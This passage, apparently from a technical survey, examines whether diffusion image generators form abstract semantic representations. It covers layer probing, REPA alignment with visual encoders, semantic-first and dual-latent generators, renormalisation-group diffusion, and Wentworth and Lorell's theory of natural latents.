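The layer that best separated classes also depended on the images. The second stage of the up path worked best for pet breeds. In Caltech-101, whose classes are as different as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck features were the most specific to one class, while the second stage picked out sketches or white backgrounds. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to tell a ship from an elephant but not one breed from another.

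They measure how specific a feature is by the standard deviation of the class numbers of the pictures that activate it most. A weakness of this measure is that a mixture of classes 3 and 4 counts as purer than a mixture of classes 3 and 90. They also trained small classifiers on the activations, which avoids this problem. By that test, the second stage was also the best for Caltech-101, but its lead over the bottleneck was much smaller than for pets.

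Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, argues that diffusion models have no single internal space that represents the whole picture. In an older generator such as StyleGAN, one compact vector determines nearly everything about the picture. Schaerf describes an experiment to find an equivalent in diffusion models by generating two pictures in parallel and copying activations from the first into the second, one layer at a time. No single layer's activations carried over the whole picture.

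Almost every model had separate layers that affected structure, content, and colour and surface detail, but the position and order of these layers varied between models. The content layers came after the surface layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but before them in most models. The most important layers were in the bottleneck and early up path in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the up path in Kandinsky.

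This is good evidence for specialisation and against a fixed hierarchy of abstraction. It also shows how much results depend on the method. Surkov and colleagues found that the bottleneck had little effect in SDXL Turbo, a model derived from Stable Diffusion XL. The two results are not directly comparable, because replacing a layer's entire output is a much larger change than adding a few features to one block's update, and because SDXL Turbo had further training.

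### How much comes from the text encoder

When a probe of the U-Net succeeds, the U-Net may only be passing on information from the text encoder. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) conclude in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* that this is largely what happens.

Braunstein and colleagues used 1,000 nouns, such as "bear", as prompts and generated 50 pictures for each. People had rated the thing each noun names from 1 to 5 on 229 questions, including whether it is dangerous, whether it has corners and whether they love it. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the layers of CLIP's text encoder, the U-Net's bottleneck and the U-Net's output, then tested the probes on nouns left out of training.

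Nearly all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those on the final latent. The most accurate predictions came from CLIP's last layer, before diffusion begins. Errors were higher at the bottleneck, where they stayed nearly constant over the 50 rounds, and higher still at the U-Net's output, where they grew during the early rounds. Probes predicted physical properties less accurately than other properties, even though the network generates images. Braunstein and colleagues describe the diffusion process as a visual decoder for meaning that CLIP has already encoded.

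The test's design favours this conclusion, because a noun's ratings are the same for all 50 of its pictures. The U-Net receives information about the noun only through CLIP, so its activations can't contain more information about the ratings than CLIP's output does. Diffusion could at best have made the ratings easier to decode with a linear probe, and it didn't. The experiment doesn't test what varies between pictures with the same prompt, such as where a bear stands, which way it faces and whether it is a cub.

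Layout is the clearest example of something the U-Net contributes. CLIP's text output is the same for every starting noise, so if two pictures have the same prompt but different layouts, the difference must arise in the U-Net. The layout that Tinaz and colleagues could read early in denoising probably comes partly from the U-Net, although they did not separate that part from what the caption implies.

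The evidence that the layers represent the kind of object is mixed. Kim and colleagues could tell breeds apart with an empty prompt, so the text encoder could not have supplied the breed. But they gave the U-Net a nearly clean photograph, and recognising a breed in a photograph is different from choosing one during generation. The U-Net had also been trained on captioned pictures. Kwon, Jeong and Uh edited images through the bottleneck of models trained without captions, so a generator can evidently develop editable features for content without a text encoder, even if Stable Diffusion gets much of its content from one. Braunstein and colleagues propose testing models without text next.

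Finding an interpretable feature that changes a picture is not enough to show that the denoising network formed the concept. Surkov and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and used its features to steer Kandinsky, a generator that takes such embeddings as input. The same method steers Stable Cascade, which also accepts CLIP embeddings. In both cases the features belong to CLIP, and the generator only has to render them.

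### Results from diffusion transformers

Researchers have extended these methods to diffusion transformers, and several 2026 studies report that early blocks determine the content and late blocks refine it. *TexTailor* (2026) removed the prompt's influence from different blocks of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Removing it from late blocks did less damage than removing it from earlier ones, especially to CLIP similarity.

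In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how a prompt takes effect in Qwen-Image. Its text encoder, a language model, receives each prompt in a chat format that adds a few fixed formatting tokens after the prompt. With short prompts, 76% of the attention from image positions to text went to five of these tokens. Yet these tokens contained little about the prompt when they entered the transformer. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the object in the image unchanged.

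Li and colleagues found that the object's identity reaches the deeper blocks indirectly. The first block transfers the prompt's content into the image positions. In the second block, the object's identity passes from those positions to the formatting tokens, and deeper blocks then read it from the tokens. In their account, early blocks establish the identity, middle blocks preserve it and late blocks refine the picture. During the late denoising steps, they also removed the quarter of all attention heads (the parallel units that calculate attention) that attended most to the prompt's own words. The score on GenEval fell by only 1.4 points, so a map of where a network attends can be a poor guide to which information it uses.

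Switching off parts of a network can also mislead. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) disturbed individual blocks in the part of a transformer that processes text and image together. The effect was minimal for every block except the last, because later blocks compensated. A block can therefore be important even if removing it hardly changes the picture, which makes lists that assign each block a clear role less certain.

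Xu and colleagues tested whether a single feature is enough to make a requested edit. To turn a dress red, for example, their program subtracts the text embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and picks the feature whose most typical image patches best match the difference. It then adds that feature's vector within the outline of the dress. In 1,000 test cases, the best autoencoders achieved 78 to 86% of the improvement from a reference method that had access to the activations for the desired picture.

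That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring edit strength for each case and used the same visual encoder to select the feature and score the result. Edits also changed the picture outside the outline, and those that matched the request better did not reliably change it less. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, while its side effects depend on what its vector adds to the network. A feature that responds to red may therefore change more than the redness when it is used for editing.

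To establish levels, researchers would also have to show how features depend on one another. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace such dependencies in FLUX. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. With transcoders in place of those sublayers and the attention weights held fixed, the input $u$ to any chosen feature becomes a sum:

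$$u = c + \sum_i z_i\,w_i + r$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of an earlier feature, and $w_i$ is the total strength of the routes from it to the chosen feature. The constant $c$ combines the offsets, and $r$ combines the contributions of the raw inputs and the transcoders' errors. Repeating the calculation for the most important earlier features gives a graph of what led to the chosen feature's activity.

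The graphs show that features depend mostly on the prompt in early denoising rounds and increasingly on the image itself in later ones. Mazur and colleagues then tested the graphs by changing features and having annotators judge the pictures without knowing which were edited. One test concerned colour priors, the colours a model usually gives certain objects. Changing features chosen from a graph overcame the prior more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen only because they were active at the same time.

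These graphs give better evidence of structure than a probe can, because they identify which features contribute to which others, and Mazur and colleagues checked the results in finished pictures. But the graphs cover only small parts of the network. Each one explains a single feature at one position and one denoising step, and the transcoders cover 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies. The graphs reveal particular chains of features, but they do not show that all content features form a level above all texture features.

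## Generators built with separate semantic and texture latents

In an ordinary denoising network, content features are spread over many blocks and mixed with detail features. Since 2024, many designers have taken content features from a visual encoder, usually DINOv2, instead of relying on the generator to learn them by itself. Some use the encoder's output as a training target, and others make the generator produce it, either in place of the usual latent or alongside it.

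### Training a generator to match a visual encoder

In *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), Yu, Kwak and colleagues examined SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that generates ImageNet pictures from a class label. After 7 million training steps, a linear classifier could recognise objects from the network's activations, but much less accurately than from DINOv2's output. Accuracy peaked at layer 20 of 28 and then fell quickly, which suggests that the last layers work mainly on fine detail. Yu and colleagues argue that denoising is a poor way to learn features for content, because a network that has to reproduce every detail does not learn which details to discard.

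Their method, representation alignment (REPA), adds a second loss to the usual one:

$$L_{\text{REPA}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{sim}\big(y_n,\;p(h_n)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_n$ is DINOv2's vector for patch $n$ of the clean picture, and $h_n$ is the generator's activation at the same patch, given the noisy latent. A small network $p$ maps $h_n$ to a vector with the same number of entries as $y_n$, and sim is the cosine similarity. The generator thus learns to predict DINOv2's vectors for the clean picture from a noisy latent. DINOv2 and $p$ are needed only during training.

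With REPA, SiT-XL reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 training steps. Without it, the same network reached 8.3 after 7 million, so REPA made training more than 17 times faster.

Yu and colleagues concluded that encoders with better semantic features make better targets, but one of their results complicates this. When they applied the loss at layer 16 of a smaller generator instead of layer 8, a linear classifier recognised objects more accurately from the aligned activations (71.1% instead of 68.1%), but the FID worsened from 10.0 to 12.1. They suspect that the later layers must be left unconstrained to model detail.

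### Global meaning or spatial structure

An encoder's output contains information about what the whole picture shows and about how its patches relate to one another. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested which of these accounts for REPA's benefit. They used 27 visual encoders as targets. For global meaning, they measured how accurately a linear classifier recognises ImageNet classes from the encoder's output. For spatial structure, one of their measures was

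$$\text{LDS}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{near}}\big[\text{sim}(y_i,y_j)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{far}}\big[\text{sim}(y_i,y_j)\big]$$

which is high if nearby patches have similar vectors and distant patches do not. Across the 27 encoders, the correlation between classification accuracy and the generator's FID had a strength of only 0.26. For LDS and three similar measures, it was between 0.85 and 0.89.

A much more accurate encoder can lead to a worse generator. PE-Core-G has 1.88 billion parameters and an accuracy of 82.8%, and the generator trained with it had an FID of 32.3. A much smaller encoder derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks has an accuracy of 53.1%, but led to a better FID of about 21.

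Singh and colleagues also changed the target directly. Adding DINOv2's summary of the whole picture to every patch vector raised classification accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5%, but worsened the FID from 19.2 to 25.4. They then tried roughly the opposite, subtracting the picture's average vector from each patch and replacing $p$ with a small convolution, which preserves differences between neighbouring patches. With PE-Core-G as the target, these changes improved the FID from 32.4 to 18.2 after 100,000 training steps. With DINOv2, the improvement shrank from about two points after 100,000 steps to 0.24 after 400,000.

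Even SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed descriptions of local edges, improved training somewhat. Neither encodes object categories, so faster training with an outside target does not by itself show that the generator has gained semantic content.

Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, found that global meaning does matter if the generator receives it as an input. They split each patch vector into the picture's average $\bar y$ and the patch's difference from it, $\tilde y_n$, and split the generator's converted activations into $\bar h$ and $\tilde h_n$ in the same way. With every vector scaled to length one before the split, the similarity in REPA's loss becomes

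$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \text{sim}\big(y_n,p(h_n)\big)=\bar y^{\,T}\bar h+\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \tilde y_n^{\,T}\tilde h_n$$

The cross terms disappear because the differences from an average add up to zero. Ji and colleagues could therefore train on either part alone. They found that most of REPA's improvement in FID comes from the second part, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' findings.

The generator then received $\bar y$ as an additional input and was still trained with the REPA loss. After 400,000 steps, a small generator had an FID of 9.3, compared with 24.4 for REPA alone. At generation time there is no picture to average, so a separate model produces the vector, much like DALL-E 2's prior.

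The two results are consistent because a loss can only train a network to extract information that its input contains. Under heavy noise, the latent contains little information about the whole picture, so the generator learned hardly anything about $\bar y$ from REPA alone beyond what the class label implies. Supplying $\bar y$ removes that limit, and Ji and colleagues found that it also helps the generator learn the differences between patches.

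The class label may also make global meaning look less useful than it is. All these generators receive the object's class as input, so they mostly lack information about layout. Spatial structure in this sense is largely information about which patches belong together, which is part of semantic content but concerns layout more than the kind of object.

### Generating in the encoder's own space

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the image encoder entirely with a visual encoder. A representation autoencoder combines an unchanged visual encoder, such as DINOv2, with a decoder trained to turn the encoder's patch vectors back into pixels. The diffusion model generates these patch vectors. A linear classifier recognises the ImageNet class from DINOv2's vectors with 84.5% accuracy, compared with about 8% for the latent of Stable Diffusion's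 autoencoder.

These semantic vectors were at first harder to generate. A standard diffusion transformer had an FID of 23.1 with DINOv2's vectors and 7.1 with Stable Diffusion's latent. Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's width, meaning how many numbers it uses per position. Each DINOv2 vector has $n=768$ numbers, and the added noise varies independently in all of them. A network of width $d$ can pass on only $d$ independent directions. If it trains on a single picture, its average squared error is therefore at least

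$$\frac{n-d}{n}$$

At a network width of 384 this limit is 0.5, and the measured error was 0.52. At a width of 768 the error fell to 0.024. After Zheng and colleagues widened the network, adjusted the noise schedule and trained the decoder to tolerate slightly noisy vectors, the FID eventually fell to 1.51 without guidance. So whether a more semantic code is easier to generate depends heavily on how well the network suits it.

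The main drawback of the representation autoencoder is less accurate reconstruction. Pan and colleagues measured a PSNR of 18.86 decibels for it and 28.59 for the image autoencoder they use in Semantic-First Diffusion. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 29 and 9 brightness levels out of 255. In one example, the representation autoencoder distorts the colours and loses a small printed "40 g", while the image autoencoder keeps the lettering legible.

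DINOv2 loses detail because its training does not require it to preserve the exact pixels, not because its output is too small. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, it outputs 256 vectors of 768 numbers, or 196,608 in total, the same as the number of colour values in the picture.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report better reconstructions than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with an FID of 0.49 against 0.62. The Stable Diffusion latent in their comparison was half the size of the one Pan and colleagues used. FID can also miss a wrong colour or a changed word.

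### Two latents on two clocks

Semantic-First Diffusion keeps the accurate image latent and adds a semantic one. DINOv2 encodes a 256 by 256 pixel image as a 16 by 16 grid of patch vectors, and a separately trained autoencoder compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 16. The image autoencoder's texture latent has 32 numbers for each position on the same grid, so the diffusion transformer works on 48 numbers per position.

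Each latent has its own clock, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). If $x_0$ is noise and $x_1$ is the clean latent, the noisy latent at time $t$ is

$$x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$$

A single number $u$, which runs from 0 to $1+\Delta$, sets the semantic clock $t_s$ and the texture clock $t_z$:

$$t_s=\min(u,1),\qquad t_z=\max(0,\,u-\Delta)$$

The head start $\Delta$ is 0.3 in the main model, which divides generation into three phases:

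| Phase | Semantic clock | Texture clock | Share of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics only | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 23% |
| Both latents | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 54% |
| Texture only | 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 23% |

At $u=0.8$, for example, the semantic clock reads 0.8 and the texture clock reads 0.5. If both clean latents have variance one, the signal-to-noise ratio, $t^2/(1-t)^2$, is 16 for the semantic latent and 1 for the texture latent. One transformer receives both latents, both clock readings and the class label, and estimates how to update each latent. It can therefore use a fairly clear description of the content while the texture latent is still half noise. When both latents are finished, the program discards the semantic latent and decodes the picture from the texture latent.

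The head start gives some information priority, as a diffusion model's coarse-to-fine order does. But designers set this order directly, and it separates semantic features from textural ones rather than low frequencies from high ones.

### What the ablation isolates

Pan and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, training a generator with 675 million parameters for 400,000 steps each time:

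| System | FID |
|---|---|
| Texture latent only | 8.17 |
| REPA added | 7.08 |
| Semantic latent added, no head start | 5.24 |
| Head start of 0.3 added | 3.03 |

Using DINOv2 as a training target while keeping the latent the same lowers the FID from 8.17 to 7.08. REPA is still useful in the finished system, where removing it raises the FID from 3.03 to 4.15. Predicting DINOv2's features and generating them are therefore not interchangeable, even though both rely on the same encoder.

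The next drop, to 5.24, comes from generating a semantic latent at the same pace as the texture latent. The pictures improve even though the network now has to produce 50% more numbers at each position and the decoder never receives the additional ones.

The drop from 5.24 to 3.03 comes from the change in timing, since the head start adds no information and almost no computation. It is the largest of the three improvements, but it also depends on content, because without a semantic latent there would be nothing to start early.

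The content of the semantic latent matters more than its size. The FID was 3.03 when the visual encoder was DINOv2, 4.15 with SigLIP, 4.89 with CLIP and 6.29 with MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden patches. When Pan and colleagues shrank the semantic latent from 16 numbers per position to two, the FID rose only to 3.90.

Pan and colleagues also varied the head start from 0 to 1. The FID improved as the head start rose to 0.3, then steadily worsened. At 1, the system finishes the semantic latent before it begins the texture latent, as DALL-E 2 finishes its content code before the decoder starts. They attribute the poorer result to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the network learns to draw texture from the semantic latents of real photographs, but during generation it uses the imperfect ones it has produced itself. With a smaller head start, it also learns to work from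 semantic latents that are still noisy.

This result counts against a strict division into a finished plan and its rendering, since planning and rendering overlap for more than half of the schedule in the best system. A useful control would give the texture latent the head start instead, to test whether semantics have to lead or whether staggering the two latents helps in itself.

The head start also improved ReDi, an earlier system that generates a simpler compression of DINOv2's features alongside an image latent. Its FID fell from 5.33 to 4.41. The whole method improved FID less, from 4.52 to 4.14, when the image latent came from VA-VAE, an autoencoder trained to make its latent resemble a visual encoder's features. Pan and colleagues suggest that a separate clock helps less when the latent already mixes semantics and texture.

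Semantic-First Diffusion trains quickly, reaching an FID of 6.22 after 120,000 steps, while the same transformer without semantic help reached 6.50 after 4 million. But the 120,000 steps don't include the training of DINOv2 or the million steps spent training the semantic autoencoder, where much of the learning took place.

With guidance, Semantic-First Diffusion has a lower (better) FID than the representation autoencoder, 1.06 compared with 1.13. Without guidance, its FID is higher, 2.54 compared with 1.51. When guided FIDs are this low, they are little help in judging which pictures look better.

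### Text prompts and stronger compression

All of these systems generate images of ImageNet classes. The SeFi Team extended Semantic-First Diffusion to text prompts in *SeFi-Image* (2026), with models of 1, 2 and 5 billion parameters trained on 450 million captioned images and 28 million synthetic pictures of text. In a smaller comparison on 50 million images, the method improved prompt following at every model size tested, and a 2-billion-parameter model with the method beat a 4-billion-parameter model without it. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the head start contributes.

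The head start is shorter than in the ImageNet model. It is 0.2 at low resolutions and 0.1 from 768 pixels upwards.

The weakness of purely semantic latents is more serious in text-to-image models, which often have to draw legible words. On about 3,000 pictures full of text, the SeFi Team reports a PSNR of 14.3 for a representation autoencoder and 30.9 for its own texture autoencoder. On a measure of how well the characters are preserved, where 1 is perfect, the representation autoencoder scored 0.04 and the texture autoencoder 0.96. Such an accurate texture latent would be harder to generate without the semantic latent. Drawing text well still takes a large generator as well as a good latent, since the 5-billion-parameter model scored 0.978 on a benchmark of long passages of text in pictures, while the two smaller ones scored only about 0.85.

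Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DC-SAE*, tested the combination with stronger compression, at a downsampling factor of 32. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels then has only 64 positions. They shrank each picture to half its width and height before passing it to DINOv2, and trained an additional encoder on the pixels. The FIDs after 80 passes through the training data were as follows:

| Latent | FID of generated pictures |
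|---|---|
| Semantic only | 7.15 |
| Pixel only | 11.04 |
| Both, trained together | 4.27 |

The semantic latent alone reconstructs images with a PSNR of about 15 dB, so it fails as an autoencoder at this compression. It still gives a better generator than the pixel latent alone, which preserves detail but is hard to learn.

Unlike Semantic-First Diffusion, DC-SAE passes both latents to the decoder. When Huang and colleagues blanked out the semantic latent, the reconstructions hardly changed, while blanking out the pixel latent ruined them. But the semantic latent did affect what the pixel encoder learned during joint training. When they trained the pixel autoencoder alone and added DINOv2's features only when training the generator, the FID worsened from 4.02 to 5.64. The separately trained autoencoder reconstructed images more accurately than the joint one, but an earlier version of it,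 with accuracy similar to the joint one's, still led to an FID of 5.40.

### Generators that work directly on pixels

Pixel-space models such as the transformer JiT are a useful comparison because they have no image autoencoder, and many don't use a visual encoder either. *RouteREPA* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding REPA to a small JiT model improved its FID from 42.0 to 35.1 after 100 passes through the training data, so help from a visual encoder speeds up learning from pixels too.

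But REPA conflicts more with the generator's own task when the generator works on pixels rather than latents. Tan and colleagues trained a decoder to recover the picture from JiT's intermediate activations, and REPA made this harder. It had no such effect on a version of the same transformer that works on latents. They explain that JiT's activations have to carry all the pixel detail, while DINOv2's features omit much of it. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary REPA can also worsen the FID late in training and make similar pictures less varied.

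Tan and colleagues reduce the conflict by having the network learn a weight $g$ between 0 and 1 for each channel of its activations. The rest of the generator uses the activations multiplied by $g$, and the alignment loss uses them multiplied by $1-g$. This lowered the small model's FID to 30.4. A larger model needed fewer than 100 training passes to match the result of 600 passes of ordinary training. No one assigns channels to content or detail. The network learns this division, although the alignment loss encourages it.

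With enough training, pixel models can score about as well without semantic features from an outside model. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, the pixel model SiD2 has a guided FID of 1.38 after 1,280 passes through the data, while SiT with REPA has 1.42 after 800. As measured by FID, the main benefit of outside semantic features is faster learning.

### Whether the separation is the generator's own

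These systems give little support to the second step in the argument for abstraction, which requires the model to form the separation itself. Designers choose the visual encoder, the size of each latent and the head start. The generator learns to use the split, but its loss requires it to produce both latents whether or not it would have formed a similar split on its own.

Models trained without help from DINOv2 are better evidence. Yu and colleagues compared which pictures SiT and DINOv2 each represent as similar, and found some agreement. It grew with model size and longer training, but stayed weaker than the agreement between DINOv2 and another self-supervised encoder. Generators thus seem to develop features like DINOv2's gradually on their own. However, close agreement isn't needed to generate well. When Tan and colleagues trained JiT and its latent counterpart to about the same FID,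 JiT agreed with DINOv2 much less than the latent model did.

### Whether a redundant latent can be an abstraction

The third step in the argument is that the semantic part is an abstraction of the image. One objection is that the texture latent in Semantic-First Diffusion already contains everything the picture shows, so the semantic latent looks more like a training aid than a separate level of description.

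One can reply that every abstraction is redundant once the full detail is available. A map adds nothing to a complete survey of the land, but it makes a route easier to plan. The same holds for probabilities. The texture latent $z$ determines the picture almost exactly, and the semantic latent $s$ is computed from the picture, so $s$ is nearly a function of $z$. It follows that, approximately,

$$p(z)=p(s)\,p(z\,|\,s)$$

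The generator can first fix a small description and then choose among the texture latents that fit it. The SeFi Team similarly argues that a semantic latent narrows the range of possible textures. On this view, a summary that makes the details easier to learn does what an abstraction should do, even if it is redundant.

The reply answers the charge of redundancy, but the equation holds for any summary of the picture, including its average colour or a thumbnail. Faster learning doesn't establish abstraction either, because edge descriptors can also speed up training. The comparison between encoders is stronger evidence, since DINOv2's features worked much better than MAE's in the same system. That may be because they identify objects or because they group patches well, and the FIDs don't show which. The semantic latent is therefore a useful summary of the picture, but this isn't enough to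 show that it describes the scene at a higher level.

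## Abstraction as a summary that makes the parts independent

Almost any summary of a picture makes the remaining detail easier to predict, so a definition of abstraction must specify which summaries count. A well-tested approach in physics is to drop the details that make no difference at larger scales.

### Coarse-graining in physics

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but predicting how it pushes on a piston takes only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. *The Plan* (John Wentworth, 2025) explains that each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only conserved quantities, such as the total energy, still help to predict anything. The other details can be dropped because they have no lasting effect on the rest of the gas, whereas an autoencoder drops detail because viewers don't notice it.

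The renormalisation group is a method for dropping detail one scale at a time. Applied to pictures, it separates the coarse waves $\phi^{<}$, with frequencies below a cut-off $q$, from the fine waves $\phi^{>}$ above it. It then adds up the probabilities of all pictures that have the same coarse waves:

$$p_q(\phi^{<})=\int p(\phi^{<},\phi^{>})\,d\phi^{>}$$

Lowering $q$ repeats the process at the next scale. The method removes short-range variation while preserving every correlation at longer ranges. Physicists value it because systems that differ in their small details often behave alike at large scales.

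Cotler and Rezchikov (2023), in *Renormalizing Diffusion Models*, explain that renormalization group schemes can take the form of a diffusion process, so a diffusion model can learn to run them backwards. They apply this to physics. Sheshmani, You and colleagues (2024), in *Renormalization Group flow, Optimal Transport and Diffusion-based Generative Model*, built an image generator on the same principle and report much shorter training than for diffusion on pixels.

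Masuki and Ashida (2025), in *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows*, give the noise schedule explicitly. For a wave of frequency $k$, the noisy version is

$$\phi_t=\sqrt{K}\,\phi_0+\sqrt{\frac{1-K}{k^2}}\;\epsilon,\qquad K=\frac{q^2}{q^2+k^2}$$

$K$ is close to 1 for waves much coarser than the cut-off and close to 0 for much finer ones. As $q$ falls, the waves disappear from fine to coarse, and the network no longer processes those finer than the cut-off. On small photographs of objects and faces, a few hundred steps gave pictures about as good as those from a standard diffusion model with a thousand steps.

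Masuki and Ashida's process seems closer to standard diffusion than they suggest. They write that standard diffusion overlooks structure at multiple scales, but dividing their noisy wave by $\sqrt{K}$ gives $\phi_0+\epsilon/q$, where the noise is equally strong at every frequency, like the white noise of standard diffusion. Rescaling a wave loses no information, so on images the two processes destroy the same information in the same order. The gains must come from other changes, such as the schedule, the weighting of errors and leaving out the waves that noise has already erased.

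*GUD* (2024) describes two further differences between renormalisation and standard diffusion. The first is that renormalisation works on frequencies, while standard diffusion works on pixels. The second is that standard diffusion turns every dataset into the same white noise. The first difference matters less than it seems, because white noise is independent across frequencies as well as pixels.

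*Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (2026) adds a step that drops grid points as the data become coarser. This keeps the distance over which the model needs information roughly constant as the grid grows, so each stage of generation can rely mostly on nearby points.

These results show that diffusion can reverse a coarse-graining, but not that the coarse description of a photograph is an abstraction in the way that temperature is. A thumbnail can preserve the fading light at dusk but lose the dose on a medicine label. Temperature is useful because it is the same in every part of a gas and accounts for what distant parts have in common. The definition of a natural latent formalizes this property.

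### Mediation and redundancy

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, introduced the idea at the end of 2023 in a blog post, *Natural Latents: The Math*. They explained it with everyday examples in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). The latest version of the theory is in their paper *Natural Latents* (2025).

Divide a system into parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$, such as patches of a picture. A natural latent $\Lambda$ is a variable that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

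$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n\,|\,\Lambda]=\prod_{i}P[X_i\,|\,\Lambda]$$

The second, redundancy, requires each part to reveal $\Lambda$ by itself:

$$H(\Lambda\,|\,X_i)=0\quad\text{for every } i$$

Here $H(\Lambda|X_i)$ is the entropy of $\Lambda$ given part $i$, the average number of bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ left after seeing that part. In practice, both conditions hold only up to small errors. Redundancy here means that several parts of one picture contain the same information, not that a semantic latent repeats what a texture latent already contains.

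The 2023 post uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which $\Lambda$ must be recoverable from the other parts together when any one part is missing. This condition covers more cases but gives weaker guarantees.

The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation (the parts are independent given $\Lambda$) and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy (each part determines $\Lambda'$), then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. With two parts, computing $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ always gives the same answer as computing it from $X_2$. Given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are too. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so $\Lambda$ leaves no uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. *Stability of natural latents in information-theoretic terms*, a post by another writer, gives a compact algebraic proof.

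The theorem also holds approximately. With two parts,

$$H(\Lambda'\,|\,\Lambda)\le \epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the two errors measure in bits how far each condition is from holding exactly. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias makes the batches independent, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. Either batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails form the majority in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

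A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. It is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, and it contains everything that each part reveals. Any two natural latents for the same parts therefore contain the same information, although they may encode it differently.

This is why Wentworth and Lorell connect the idea with communication between people and AI systems. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a variable that makes those parts independent. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable could be either $X_1$ or $X_2$, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two independent, so each part alone has to determine Alice's variable.

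A natural latent doesn't always exist. Three flips of a biased coin have none, because the flips are independent only once the bias is known, and no single flip reveals it. If 1,000 flips are divided into two halves, the bias is a good natural latent. The definition therefore can't be applied until someone chooses the parts. The parts usually have to be large enough to reveal the latent and far enough apart that neighbouring details don't link them.

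### A brick wall

In a photograph of a brick wall that fills the frame, the parts could be patches of about 25 bricks each, with gaps between the patches. The candidate latent is the size and colour of the bricks. Redundancy nearly holds because any patch shows both. Mediation nearly holds too because, given the size and colour, the chips and stains in one patch are almost no help in predicting those in another.

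Some invented numbers make the two conditions concrete. Suppose the average redness of a wall varies from one wall to another with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, while single bricks vary around their own wall's average with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 25 bricks then has a typical error of $10/\sqrt{25}=2$ levels, so one patch is enough for a good estimate. Before anyone knows which wall it is, the averages of two patches have a correlation of

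$$\frac{20^2}{20^2+2^2}\approx 0.99$$

Once the wall's true average is known, the correlation is zero. If each patch held only one brick, the typical error would be 10 levels and redundancy would be poor.

The latent has to be the average of the process that produced the wall, not the exact average of the bricks in the picture. Knowing the exact average and every patch but one would reveal the average of the last patch, so the patches would no longer be independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this distinction with rolls of a die.

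Brick size and colour are not quite enough to make the patches of a brick wall independent, because bricks lie in rows. A mortar line in one patch predicts the height of the mortar lines in patches far to the side. The latent therefore also has to include the position of the rows, which can be read from any patch. Gram matrices leave position out, which may help explain why they reproduce brick walls badly. Grass should be easier, because its blades don't follow a common grid.

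### A dog's head and legs

For a dog, let one part be the head and the other the legs. Several variables might be the natural latent between them:

| Candidate | Do the head and the legs each reveal it? | Are they independent once it is known? |
|---|---|---|
| The animal is a dog | Mostly | No, they still share coat, size and pose |
| Colour and type of coat | Mostly | No, they still share size and pose |
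| Dog, coat, size and the direction it faces | Roughly | More nearly, but they still share breed |
| All of these, with breed and exact pose | No | Nearly |

Information that the parts share only partly causes a problem, as it does with the three coin flips. For example, a dog's legs narrow down its breed but don't determine it. If the latent leaves out breed, the head and legs can still be partly predicted from each other, but if it includes breed, the whole latent can no longer be recovered from the legs.

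*Natural Latents: The Concepts* offers position and orientation as a better candidate for the summary of a rigid object. Someone who knows the shape of a wooden chair can work out both from any one of its legs. Given the chair's position and orientation, the small vibrations of its parts are roughly independent. A dog bends, so this summary works less well for its whole body than for its head.

In the post's examples about dogs in general, the parts are either large random sets of dogs or the properties of one animal. The general properties of dogs are a natural latent between the sets. Whether an animal is a dog is approximately a natural latent between its properties, such as its face, fur, bark and genome. Neither example implies that "dog" is a natural latent between regions of one photograph.

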